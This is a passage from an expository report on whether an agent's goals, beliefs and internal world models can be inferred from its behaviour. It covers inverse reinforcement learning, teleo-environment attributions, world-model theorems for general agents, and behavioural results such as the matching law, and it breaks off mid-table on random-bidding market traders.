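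An externalist can accept this conclusion. Dennett's interpreter already assumes that agents are mostly rational and want things like food and comfort. If such assumptions are part of what "want" means, a perfect minimiser of −*R* is the same agent as a perfect maximiser of *R*, under a perverse description. This is a good reply to the reversed pair and the zero reward, but less helpful when people really are irrational. A man who buys a lottery ticket every week may misjudge the odds, or he may enjoy a few days of hope. Assuming he is mostly rational doesn't settle how much of his buying is due to error.

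Most later work fixes the planner in advance. A popular choice is Boltzmann rationality, on which people choose better options more often but not always. For a single choice, the probability of picking option *x* is proportional to *e* to the power β*R*(*x*), where β measures how reliably the person chooses. Suppose Clara picks tea 64 per cent of the time, coffee 32 per cent and juice 4 per cent. Then

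- β × [*R*(tea) − *R*(coffee)] = ln(64/32) ≈ 0.69
- β × [*R*(coffee) − *R*(juice)] = ln(32/4) ≈ 2.08

Whatever β is, her preference for coffee over juice is three times as strong as her preference for tea over coffee. If she never made mistakes, she would always choose tea from this menu, and we would learn nothing about how she compares coffee with juice.

Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who is wrong about β will still rank all possible policies correctly, but may rank them wrongly if the person departs from the Boltzmann model in any other way. The observer can still work out which policies are best, provided that the person takes the best actions more often than any others. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reaches a similar limit for agents still learning what is best for them. If we know only that such an agent's average shortfall eventually disappears, we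 can infer its preferred action in each state and nothing more. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data too, but found this difficult in practice, according to Skalse and Abate.

### Attributing goals and beliefs together

Inverse reinforcement learning usually takes the agent's surroundings as known. McGregor, timorl and Virgo ask more generally which combinations of goals and beliefs fit a system's behaviour. They describe the system by a transducer, which gives the probability of each possible output at the present step. After each output and input, the transducer becomes another one, which does the same for the next step. The transducer is the system's full policy, in this report's terms, and contains nothing about its internal structure. McGregor and colleagues imagine a theorist who knows this policy completely, so any remaining ambiguity isn't due to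 a shortage of data.

They pair the policy with what they call a teleo-environment, from the Greek *telos*, meaning an end or goal. This is a transducer that works in the other direction, taking the system's outputs and returning its inputs. At each step it also produces a signal, either "success" or "nothing", which the system can't see. The goal is to bring about success at least once. Let *S*(π, ε) be the probability that policy π does so in teleo-environment ε. Then π is optimal for ε if

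*S*(π, ε) ≥ *S*(π′, ε) for every policy π′.

When π is optimal for ε, McGregor and colleagues call ε a permissible attribution. We may then treat the system as if it believed its surroundings worked as ε describes and wanted the success that ε defines, even if its real surroundings are quite different. For example, we might treat a moth circling a lamp as if it believed the lamp was the moon.

Every system has at least one permissible attribution. In the "doom" environment, the system never succeeds, whatever it does. Every policy therefore has zero probability of success, so all policies are optimal. This attribution is the counterpart of the zero reward and is equally uninformative.

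One can also ask whether some teleo-environment makes π the only optimal policy. In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor and colleagues prove that this is possible if and only if π is deterministic, meaning that it leaves nothing to chance. For any deterministic policy, they construct an environment in which each step has a 3/4 chance of success for as long as the system does what π would do. After the first departure, the system is in the doom environment for ever. A system that follows π will therefore succeed sooner or later with probability 1. One that departs from π at the third step has only three chances, so its probability of success is

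1 − (1/4)³ = 63/64.

The proof in the other direction uses the fact that any policy involving chance is a mixture of other policies. Suppose π amounts to following π₁ with probability α and π₂ the rest of the time. Then

*S*(π, ε) = α*S*(π₁, ε) + (1 − α)*S*(π₂, ε).

An average can't be higher than both of the numbers that go into it, so π₁ or π₂ does at least as well as π.

A deterministic policy can thus be the only best policy for a given goal and environment, but it can also be the only best policy for others. For example, changing each step's chance of success in the construction from 3/4 to 1/2 changes the environment but not the uniquely optimal policy. The goal and the beliefs can also differ. A mouse that always goes right may want cheese and believe it is on the right, or it may want to avoid a cat and believe the cat is on the left. McGregor and colleagues contrast this with the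 classical theorems of decision theory, which also allow several representations of the same preferences, but only ones that differ in fairly simple ways.

Permissible beliefs also change with experience. Suppose a system needs only one success and has just tried something with a 0.9 chance of success. If it succeeded, it is now in room X, where action A would bring a second success. If it failed, it is in room Y, where only action B brings success. It can't tell the rooms apart. A would add nothing to the 0.9 chance that it has already succeeded, while B would raise the total to 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. An optimal system therefore takes B, as if it were certain of being in Y, even though by ordinary Bayesian reasoning it is probably in X.

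McGregor and colleagues prove that something similar happens in general. If π is optimal for ε, then after any exchange the rest of π is optimal for an updated version of ε. The update uses Bayes' rule to condition on what the system did and sensed, and on the supposition that it has not yet succeeded. They call this value-laden filtering, because the goal affects the belief. Ordinary Bayesian updating also works if we rewrite ε so that success can happen only once. The system's behaviour is therefore consistent with both being sure that it is in Y, as value-laden filtering implies, and thinking that it is probably in X but has nothing left to gain there, as ordinary updating implies.

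The result about chance doesn't always hold for systems with limited abilities. McGregor and colleagues discuss the absent-minded driver, a well-known problem in decision theory. In a simple version, a driver needs the second exit but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always leaves at an exit, he will leave too early, and if he never does, he will drive past both. If he leaves with probability *q* each time, he takes the second exit with probability

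(1 − *q*) × *q*,

which is highest, at 1/4, when *q* = 1/2. For a driver without memory, tossing a coin is uniquely optimal.

This case gives internalists an argument. Whether tossing coins is the driver's best way to reach the second exit depends on what else he could have done, given his memory. A policy includes everything a system would do, but it doesn't show which other policies the system could have followed. A driver with a perfect memory who tossed the same coins would have the same policy, but it would be a poor way for him to reach the exit.

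### Whether agency depends on a frame of reference

McGregor and colleagues let the observer choose among the permissible goals and beliefs. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that agency itself depends on an observer's choices. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 definition of agency into four conditions and argue that applying any of them requires first deciding what to count.

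An agent must have a boundary, but where it lies can depend on how we describe the system. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. The stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, we can treat a learning program's random number generator as part of the agent or part of its environment, and the best policy may depend on which we choose. An agent must also be the source of its actions, unlike a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it. But a causal test for agents, such as Kenton and colleagues', can give different results depending on which variables the investigator includes.

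The third condition is that an agent has goals. Abel and colleagues imagine a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees. We can say that this is its goal, just as we can say that a rock's goal is to roll downhill. To exclude such cases, we need a standard for which goals are meaningful, such as Dennett's requirement that attributing them be useful. Finally, an agent has to adapt. A robot that turns left at a red light and right at a green one adapts in the sense that its output changes with its input, but not in the sense of changing the rule it follows.

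Abel and colleagues call a set of these four choices a reference frame, and conclude that a system has agency only relative to a frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition and proof to future work. Kagan and colleagues object that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

This doesn't follow from frame-dependence alone. A train passenger moves at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the platform and at zero relative to her seat, and both speeds are objective. But physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, while Abel and colleagues have no such rules for agency. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary. If no frame were better than any other, it would be true in some frames and false in others that a person is an agent and a rock is not, and there would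 be no reason to prefer the frames where it is true. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power could justify choosing one frame over another, which would bring their view close to Dennett's.

The four conditions also depend on frames to different degrees. Asking about a person and asking about a person with a stick are different questions, so naturally the answers differ. Leaving a relevant variable out of a causal model may simply be a mistake. The argument is strongest for adaptation, because both descriptions of the robot at the lights are correct. But Kagan and colleagues' requirement that an agent's rule must change has the same problem, as in the case of their two memristors. Looking inside a system therefore doesn't make a definition of agency independent of frames.

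### Whether more evidence would help

Some of the ambiguity about an agent's goals and beliefs is due only to a lack of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh's result that, if an agent always acts optimally, observing it in every possible environment would determine its rewards, except for harmless ambiguities such as whether to double every reward.

The mouse on the icy floor shows how new surroundings help reveal what an agent wants. The mouse heads right, and each time it does so it has a three in four chance of ending up on the right. It may get a reward of 1 for being on the right, so that heading right is worth 0.75 on average and heading left 0.25. Or it may like heading right, with a reward of 0.75 for doing so and 0.25 for heading left, wherever it ends up. Both explanations predict the same behaviour. If the experimenter changes the ice so that the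 mouse usually slides to the opposite side, the mouse will head left if it wants to be on the right, but will keep heading right if that is what it likes doing.

Without the new floor, the inferred reward may be badly wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward inferred in one environment can be as wrong as possible in another, however slightly the two differ. To see how, add two large rewards to the mouse's existing ones: 1,000 for heading right and arriving there, and −3,000 for heading right and sliding left. On the original ice these cancel out, since

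0.75 × 1,000 − 0.25 × 3,000 = 0,

so the mouse's behaviour is the same as before. If its chance of arriving falls to 0.74, the sum becomes 740 − 780 = −40, and the mouse turns left. Nobody would attribute such strange rewards to a mouse, but its behaviour on the original ice doesn't rule them out.

Beliefs raise the same problem. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. It knows exactly how well each one works for its present patients. Its operators are considering using it for patients who also take a second drug, which improves their blood pressure. The system might have either of two models of the world, both consistent with everything observed so far. The two models imply the following shares of good outcomes.

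| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Present patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

Both models predict the same choices for all the present patients. But if the drug improved the blood pressure of the three in five who need it, the first model predicts that the system would keep choosing B, and the second predicts that it would switch to A. Without any evidence, the system's estimate of B's advantage over A could be anything from −1 to 1. Its past behaviour does narrow that range, to between −0.4 and 0.8.

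Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for when observers can rule out at least one decision in the new setting. Roughly, this is easier if the state the intervention imposes, here good blood pressure, was already common among the patients observed. They also prove that observers can't infer from a system's behaviour alone whether it regards its decisions as fair or harmful.

An externalist who counts dispositions as part of behaviour can accept this example. The two models lead to different choices, so the operators could find out which one the system has by telling it about the second drug and seeing what it prescribes. Bellot and colleagues use such a model to represent mathematically whatever guides the system's decisions, and they don't claim that the system literally contains one.

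No experiment of this kind could decide among Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs or McGregor and colleagues' attributions, because in both results the observer already knows the full policy. Changing the effects of the system's actions doesn't help, since a full policy includes the system's response to any change it can detect. An experimenter could learn more by retraining the system under the new conditions, but the outcome would be evidence about the training process as well as the system.

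A preference for simplicity is more useful once the observer has assumed a planner. Orseau and colleagues, for example, assume that an agent usually does what is best for its goal, and then favour simple goals. This preference counts against the environment that McGregor and colleagues construct, and against a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does, because describing either means writing out the whole policy it is supposed to explain. The description "It keeps the room near the setting" is much shorter. But the observer still has to assume a planner, and two short descriptions may fit equally well.

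These results show that behaviour may leave several interpretations open, but not that anything beyond behaviour matters to what an agent wants. Two systems with the same dispositions still have the same permissible interpretations, setting aside limits on ability like the driver's. When several interpretations remain, Dennett accepts that there may be no fact about which is correct, while internalists hope to find that fact inside the agent. Their hope is sometimes reasonable, since a neuroscientist might discover whether the mouse that always goes right is representing cheese or a cat.

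Looking inside an agent helps less with distinguishing *R* from −*R*. Suppose engineers open two robots that behave identically, and find that one picks the move with the highest score while the other picks the move with the lowest penalty. The engineers wouldn't conclude that the second robot is trying to do badly, because a penalty is just a score with the sign reversed. They would assume that both robots want whatever their calculations lead them to bring about, which an outside observer also has to assume.

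## Does capable behaviour require a particular internal structure?

Two robots that behave identically can work differently inside, but perhaps only within limits. If only a few kinds of mechanism can do well at a wide range of tasks, a robot that does well at them probably contains one of those mechanisms. *Agent structure problem*, a note by Dovetail, a research group that studies the foundations of agency, conjectures that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure.

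The group uses "agent-like behaviour" to mean steering events toward a particular outcome in many different surroundings. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* gives the group's working account of agent-like structure, which has three parts. The first is a world model, which the system updates with new observations and which predicts how the surroundings will respond to its actions. The second is a planning module, which picks out possible actions and uses the world model to predict their results. The third is a representation of the system's values, which the system uses to select the best result. The group doesn't yet have a statement precise enough to prove or disprove.

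If the conjecture is true, internalists can infer the structure they care about from behaviour. Externalists can accept it too, by treating the structure as a consequence of being an agent rather than part of the definition, as Dennett does with the organisation inside a versatile believer. If it is false, some real system might do as well as an agent without working like one, and the two sides would then disagree about an actual machine as well as imaginary ones like Block's. Dovetail thinks that such systems would be less dangerous, but this would be true only if they also behaved differently in some circumstances, since a system with all the dispositions of a dangerous agent would do the same harm.

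*Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) introduced that name for results describing the kind of agent that natural selection, training or a market will tend to favour. Such results could help settle the question. The best-known examples are coherence theorems. Roughly, they show that a bettor behaves as if maximising expected utility (the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes) if no other betting strategy would do at least as well in every case and better in some. These theorems are about as-if agency, because the bettor needn't store any probabilities or values.

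### Brooks and the good regulator

The roboticist Rodney Brooks denied that intelligent behaviour needs an internal model. His robots had layers of simple control, such as one that steered away from obstacles and another that made the robot wander. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) recounts his 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look again at the chair in front of it doesn't need to store a description of the chair. In his view, all intelligent behaviour could arise from loops of sensing and acting, without explicit representations. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* leaves room for this position by describing an agent as a function from what it perceives to what it does before addressing which program computes that function.

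In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, which seemed to prove the opposite but is much weaker than the title of their paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator acts to keep some outcome steady. Conant and Ashby measured steadiness by entropy, which is lower the more predictable the outcome is, and is zero if the outcome never varies. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows that under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises entropy must always respond to the same state of the system in the same way. Conant and Ashby counted this fixed assignment of responses to states as a model.

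However, a perfect regulator can give the same response to every state. A harbour gate that stays shut keeps the water behind it level whatever the tide does, so it regulates perfectly. Because its response is always "shut", no one could learn anything about the tide from it, and Richens and colleagues reasonably refuse to call such a constant mapping from states to responses a model.

### Questioning a policy about the world

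Richens and colleagues set out to prove something closer to the title's claim. They consider environments with finitely many states, in which an agent always has at least two actions. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A world model is an approximation of these probabilities.

The agent receives a goal and acts on it. A goal is either a sequence of things to bring about, each immediately, at the next step or eventually, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either complete a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of items in its longest sequence. For some failure rate δ, the agent must achieve every goal up to a certain depth at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent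 would.

The robot's choice between repairing the machine and finding an engineer reveals something about which it is more likely to manage. Richens and colleagues use goals of this either-or form to measure a probability. Kenton and colleagues' mouse can show how. When it heads right from the middle of the icy floor, it ends up on the right with probability 0.75. Suppose an experimenter who doesn't know this figure can set the mouse goals. It must head right from the middle four times, coming back in between, and it can succeed in either of two ways:

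- by first making one move to the left, and then ending up on the right at most *k* times out of four
- by first making one move to the right, and then ending up on the right more than *k* times out of four

The first move doesn't count toward the four and serves only to declare a choice. The chances of success are as follows.

| *k* | At most *k* | More than *k* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
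| 0 | 0.004 | 0.996 | more than *k* |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | more than *k* |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.74 | more than *k* |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.32 | at most *k* |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | at most *k* |

A mouse that always chooses well switches when *k* reaches 3, and 3 out of 4 is 0.75, the probability the experimenter wanted to find. The experimenter only needs to see the mouse's first moves, not where it slides. Even a mouse with a failure rate of 0.5 would have to switch at 3, because "more than 3" succeeds with probability 0.32, which is less than half of the alternative's 0.68.

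In general a perfect agent switches at the median number of successes, which is always within one of the average. More attempts therefore give a finer estimate. A goal with *n* attempts has depth 2*n* + 1, since each attempt involves getting to the right state and then getting the right result, and the declaration adds one. If *p* is the true probability and *N* the depth, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate is wrong by at most

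√[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*N* − 1)(1 − δ))].

Take a probability of 0.5, an agent that never does worse than the best possible, and a depth of 101, which allows 50 attempts. The error is then at most

√[2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / (100 × 1)] = √0.005, or about 0.07.

This figure is cautious, since the perfect agent would switch at 25 successes out of 50, which gives exactly 0.5. But the formula also covers agents that often fail. An agent that succeeds only a quarter as often as the best possible agent has δ = 0.75, and the same guarantee of 0.07 then requires a depth of 401. For any failure rate below 1, deep enough goals make the estimate as accurate as desired.

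The result is different for agents that pursue only immediate goals. If an experimenter asks the mouse to be on the right after one move and it heads right, the experimenter learns only that heading right is at least as likely to work as heading left. Both might work with probability 0.9, or both with 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, even if an agent always makes the best choice for the next step, its policy puts no limit on the probability that an action has a particular effect, because the same policy would be equally good in surroundings where every action had the same effects.

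Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its behaviour, whereas Richens and colleagues start with a known goal and infer the agent's model of its environment. They also measure success in the actual environment, which rules out many of the strange interpretations that fit a policy when its goal and beliefs are both unknown. For example, some invented set of beliefs and desires could explain an agent that acts at random, but that agent wouldn't do well enough at deep goals to meet the theorem's standard.

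### Testing the method on trained agents

To try the method, Richens and colleagues built random surroundings with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration. They then questioned each agent using a simpler set of either-or goals. The average errors in the recovered probabilities included these:

| Goal depth | 500 steps of training | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
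|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them, but the method still worked fairly well. Using deeper goals improved its results most for the best-trained agents. The badly trained agents had probably learned the wrong probabilities, so more questioning could not have recovered the right ones.

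The experiment is less informative about whether competence requires a model, because Richens and colleagues gave these agents one. Each agent estimated the probabilities from its training and planned with them. The questioning procedure had no access to the estimates, so the experiment shows that an outsider can recover a model that an agent uses. A stronger test would question agents that were not built around a model.

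Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that real agents are competent at everything. They prove that a policy that isn't optimal and depends only on its goal and the present state will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore check an agent's competence one transition at a time, and prove a tighter error bound for the transitions that pass. In one comparison at depth 100, their bound was 0.67 per cent and the earlier one was 5.31 per cent.

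Lu and colleagues tested an agent in a maze of 625 states. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when they placed the key and door at transitions that had passed their check. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, it often got stuck in loops. Where an agent isn't competent, its behaviour also fits wrong models, so the recovered model is reliable only in parts. This seems a more realistic picture of what most agents know. But checking a transition requires its true probability or a good estimate of it, so the check can't be done from the agent's behaviour alone.

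### Chance and hidden states

The original theorem applies only to agents that never choose at random and always see the full state of their surroundings. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops both conditions but requires a failure rate below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin over every either-or goal succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, yet nothing can be learned from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that don't choose at random, goals offering a choice between two sequences are enough, whereas the original goals combined a huge number of sequences.

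The result for hidden states is odd, as Cifuentes acknowledges. An agent to which every state looks the same can still do as well as possible on the either-or goals by making the right declaration and then moving at random, since there is no time limit and it will eventually reach the required state. Only the declaration depends on the probability in question. The agent may never find out whether it has succeeded, because the goals refer to the true states. If they referred to its observations, the same agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the true states.

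In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) avoids this oddity by defining goals in terms of observations. The idea comes from predictive state representations, which Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh introduced in 2001. A test *T* is a series of actions paired with a possible observable result, and *p*_T(*h*) is the probability of that result if the agent takes those actions after history *h*. The predictive state is the list of these probabilities for a rich enough set of tests.

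The only test needed for the turnstile that costs two coins is to put in a coin and see whether the gate opens. The probability that it opens is 0 before the first coin of a pair and 1 after it, so the turnstile has two predictive states. The second turnstile has the same two predictive states, although its mechanism passes through four states. An externalist can therefore say what state the surroundings are in, and what a world model would have to predict, without mentioning anything unobservable.

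Nayebi's agents bet on whether a test will come out a certain way. If the better bet wins with probability ½ + *m*, and the agent picks the worse one with probability *w*, its success rate falls short of the best possible by the fraction

*w* × 4*m* / (1 + 2*m*).

When the better bet wins nine times in ten, *m* is 0.4, and an agent whose shortfall is under 5 per cent must choose the worse bet less than 6 per cent of the time. Nayebi requires only that the average shortfall over many tests be small, so an agent may choose at random and may fail badly on a few tests. If the agent can fully see its surroundings, a small average shortfall is still enough to recover the transition probabilities approximately. The average error falls as the number of attempts grows and the shortfall shrinks.

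Simple bets reveal less when states are hidden. An agent makes the same bet on an event with probability 0.7 as on one with probability 0.8, so even perfect betting doesn't determine the predictive state. Nayebi solves this by offering a lottery with a known chance of winning as the alternative. If that chance is 0.75, the agent should prefer the lottery to the 0.7 event, but prefer the 0.8 event to the lottery. Enough lotteries with different chances determine each probability.

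### Memory and counterfactuals

Nayebi also proves that capable agents need memory. For example, a robot might pass a green or a red lamp and then reach a junction that looks the same either way. Its charger is on the left nine times in ten after a green lamp, and one time in ten after a red lamp. A robot that bets the same way after both lamps wins half its bets on average, 44 per cent fewer than the nine in ten it could have won. Any robot that does better must respond differently after green than after red.

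The theorem doesn't require memory to take any particular form, because Nayebi counts any information about the past that the policy depends on as memory. McCarthy's thermostat has memory in this sense, whether a magnet or a memory cell preserves its last command. An externalist can agree, since this means only that the thermostat's output depends on its history.

Some knowledge about the world can't be detected in competent behaviour. Nayebi's proof compares two worlds, which one can picture with a lamp, two buttons and a hidden coin. In the first world, either button lights the lamp if the coin lands heads. In the second, button 0 lights it on heads and button 1 lights it on tails. Each button works half the time in both worlds, so no policy does better in one than in the other. But if someone presses button 0 and the lamp lights, the coin must have landed heads, so pressing button 1 instead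 would have lit the lamp in the first world but not in the second.

An agent's success at its tasks therefore can't show how it would answer such a question, even if the agent knows exactly what each action tends to do. This limits what one can learn about the agent's picture of the world, but not what one can learn about its dispositions.

### Containing a model and using one

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is fair if it means that an agent can't be good at many long tasks without somehow containing information about its surroundings. It doesn't refute Brooks, who objected to explicit representations. The theorem doesn't cover a robot with a single built-in purpose. A robot that pursues many long goals might hold the information across its control layers, with no part that an engineer would recognise as a model.

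Richens and colleagues extract the model from the policy alone, which they present as an advantage because the method works even when a system's internals are inaccessible. For the same reason, an externalist can accept everything they prove. The procedure returns the same model for any two systems with the same policy, even if one plans and the other is a lookup table like Block's. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that a model exists in the policy, but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan.

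An astronomer could work out the length of the lunar month from a printed tide table, but a sailor who looks up high water in it isn't calculating anything about the moon. The table contains the information, but it takes the astronomer's method to turn it into a statement about the moon. Similarly, the experimenter's method turns a row of first moves into the probability 0.75.

The theorem needs surprisingly little competence, which makes the gap wider. Its proof requires only that the agent do well on the either-or goals, and two small tables would be enough for that. In surroundings with 20 states and 5 actions, and with 50 attempts per goal, the first table would list the right declaration for each combination of state, action, next state and *k*:

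20 × 5 × 20 × 50 = 100,000 entries.

The second table would list which way to go from each state to reach any other, in 400 entries. A system with these tables could do as well as possible on every goal in the proof. Arguably, it stores each probability in a clumsy form, as the point in a row where "more than" changes to "at most". But it never uses the probability to predict what will happen or to compare plans, which is what the planning module in Dovetail's account is supposed to do.

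Researchers can look inside a system to find out whether it uses a model. They learn to read some feature of the surroundings, such as the position of the pieces in a board game, from the activity of a neural network. They then alter that activity and check whether the network chooses moves that suit the altered position. Richens and colleagues warn that this reasoning can be circular, since expecting the moves to change consistently comes close to assuming a causal model from the start. The danger seems limited, because the moves might not change, which would be evidence against the model.

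*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models can develop representations that mirror geography, board positions and the beliefs of characters in a story, and that in some cases researchers have shown that the models use them. It also reports that other representations are incoherent and that some answers rely on a patchwork of rules of thumb. These findings are better evidence for agent-like structure than any of the theorems so far, but they concern particular networks and don't show that every capable system must have the same structure.

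### Assumptions that could close the gap

A theorem about structure would need some assumption about structure, and the most obvious one is a limit on size. This would exclude tables like Block's, which need an entry for every history. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* therefore proposes considering only policies with a short enough description. The limit must be loose enough to allow at least one program that really is an agent, since no ten-line program does well at everything.

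A short program may still be nothing like an agent. In a maze without loops, the rule "keep to the left wall" always leads to the exit, without a model or a plan. The proposal therefore also requires success in a wide range of environments, where such simple tricks would fail. This requirement also counts against lookup tables, because any finite table will lack entries for some new situation. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so a system that handles most of them can't have stored an answer to each and must work them out.

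Even a compact system that computes its answers might do so by brute force, for example by rebuilding the relevant part of a huge table each time it acts. A limit on computing time would rule this out. An externalist can use such limits to explain why real agents have the structure they do, but not to define agency, for the reason Block gave when Dennett proposed a similar limit.

Facts about training could replace a limit on size. If a learning process tends to find compact solutions, and the resulting system does well on tasks unlike those it trained on, then it is unlikely to be using a stored list of answers. This argument establishes a probability at most, and it depends on knowing what the learning process favours. Nayebi instead assumes compactness, and proves that two agents' memories must match, apart from the labels on the states, if both agents do almost perfectly on the same tests,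 neither remembers more than the tests require, and some further conditions hold. Similarly, the smallest table that produces a turnstile's behaviour is unique apart from labels. Nayebi's result determines what an agent distinguishes, but not how it gets from those distinctions to an action.

Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem comes closer to showing that a system uses its model, because it assumes a particular layout with two stages. The first stage receives evidence about the surroundings and passes on a summary before the regulator receives its task. The second stage receives the summary and the task, and acts. If the regulator does as well as possible on enough different tasks, and the summary contains nothing superfluous, then the summary must amount to the probabilities of the possible hidden states, given the evidence. The second stage has to use the summary because it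 has no other access to the evidence.

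## What situations and interactions explain without looking inside

People often explain what agents do without knowing how they work inside. Nearly every driver stops at a red light, and the light explains this better than anything about the drivers. When the light turns amber, some drivers brake and others speed up, so to explain the difference we also need to know something about each driver.

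This suggests a test in which we observe the same agent in different situations, then different agents in the same situation. If behaviour varies a lot across situations but very little across agents, the situation explains it, and the agents' inner workings hardly matter. Several well-known results seem to fit this pattern, and they provide the best case for explaining behaviour from outside.

### Simon's ant

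In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon described an ant walking home across a beach. It goes around a pebble, climbs a small dune at an angle and stops to meet another ant. Its path is irregular and hard to describe, but the ant has only a rough sense of where its nest is and deals with obstacles as it comes to them. Simon concluded that the path's complexity comes from the beach rather than the ant.

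On a smooth floor, the same ant would walk home in a nearly straight line. Simon also thought that a different small creature with the same home might take a very similar path across the beach. The situation therefore explains the path's twists and turns, but not its overall direction, which depends on the ant's tendency to head for its nest.

Simon also suggested that people are fairly simple, and that their behaviour looks complicated mostly because their surroundings are. Chess seems to be a counterexample, since a master and a beginner play very differently from the same position. Simon avoids this problem by treating the contents of memory as part of the environment in which people think. This may be a good way to study thinking. But a person's memory is internal structure on the definitions used here, so the situation explains more only because Simon counts much of the agent as part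 of it.

He also described when a system's inner workings become visible. In ordinary use, a bridge is just a level surface for traffic, and we learn about its materials only when something overloads it. Similarly, the limits of short-term memory appear only when a task makes people keep more than a few things in mind. An outside description that works well in ordinary conditions may therefore fail in extreme ones.

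### The matching law

Skinner argued in general terms that the environment controls behaviour. The matching law puts a number on this for choices between two sources of reward. It goes back to experiments with pigeons that Herrnstein described in *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response* (1961). A pigeon can peck either of two keys. Each key makes food available at irregular intervals, and once food is due, it waits until the pigeon next pecks that key. If *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the rates at which the pigeon pecks the two keys, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the rates at which it gets food from them, then

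*B*₁ / (*B*₁ + *B*₂) = *R*₁ / (*R*₁ + *R*₂).

Suppose the first key makes food available every two minutes on average, and the second every six. A pigeon that keeps visiting both will get about 30 rewards an hour from the first and 10 from the second. The law predicts that it will make 30/40, or 75 per cent, of its pecks on the first key. If the experimenter swaps the schedules, the same pigeon should come to make 75 per cent of its pecks on the second.

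The law has a good record. *Decision making in healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task* reports that species from fruit flies to human beings match approximately, and that an option with 75 per cent of the rewards gets about 70 to 75 per cent of the responses. Researchers usually allow for the shortfall with a more general equation,

log(*B*₁/*B*₂) = *a* log(*R*₁/*R*₂) + log *b*,

where *a* is the animal's sensitivity to reward and *b* is any bias toward one option. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* gives a typical sensitivity of about 0.8 for animals, with the equation accounting for at least 90 per cent of the variation in their choices. With no bias, the pigeon's ratio of pecks would then be 3 to the power 0.8, or about 2.4 to 1, which is 71 per cent on the better key.

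The equation also fits how wild pied wagtails divide their foraging time. But according to *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff*, matching appears consistently only on schedules like the pigeon's, where the reward stays available until it is collected, so an occasional visit to the poorer option is worthwhile. Laws of this kind also fit college students poorly because, according to *Human free-operant performance varies with a concurrent task*, their responses in many experiments have varied a lot and depended little on the schedule.

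In an experiment that used the same reward schedules for all rats, researchers damaged the core of the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, in some rats and gave others sham surgery. Both groups preferred the lever that rewarded them more often, though less strongly than the simple law predicts. The rats with lesions came closer to the prediction, according to *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement*. So the schedule explains which lever rats prefer, but the strength of that preference depends partly on their brains.

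The law doesn't specify how an animal arrives at its choices. One proposal, called melioration, is that it shifts toward whichever option currently gives more reward per response. It stops shifting when the two are equal, so that

*R*₁/*B*₁ = *R*₂/*B*₂,

which is the matching law rearranged. An animal that maximised its total reward would end up in nearly the same place on the pigeon's schedules. *The active time model of concurrent choice* therefore treats matching as the least that a proposed mechanism must produce, and compares four models on finer details as well, such as the time between responses and how long an animal stays with one option. These details are also behaviour, so one can narrow down the mechanism without opening the animal.

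The rewards an animal receives depend on what it does, so the law doesn't explain behaviour by the environment alone either. A pigeon that never tried the second key would get all its food from the first and satisfy the equation perfectly. The law describes a balance that depends on both the pigeon and the apparatus, which is closer to an interaction than to control by one side.

### Traders who bid at random

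In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how much a market's success depends on its traders. They used a double auction, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and a trade happens whenever a bid meets an asking price. Each buyer has a private value for the good and each seller a private cost. A trade between a buyer with a value of 100 and a seller with a cost of 40 creates a gain of 60, however they split it. The market's efficiency is the total gain from all trades as a share of the greatest total possible.

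Gode and Sunder ran five such markets with business students, and ran them again with programs that chose their bids and asks at random. Some of the programs had a budget limit that kept them from buying above their value or selling below their cost, and others had no limit.

| Traders | Average efficiency |
|---|---|
| Business students | about 98% |
| Random, within a budget | about 99% |
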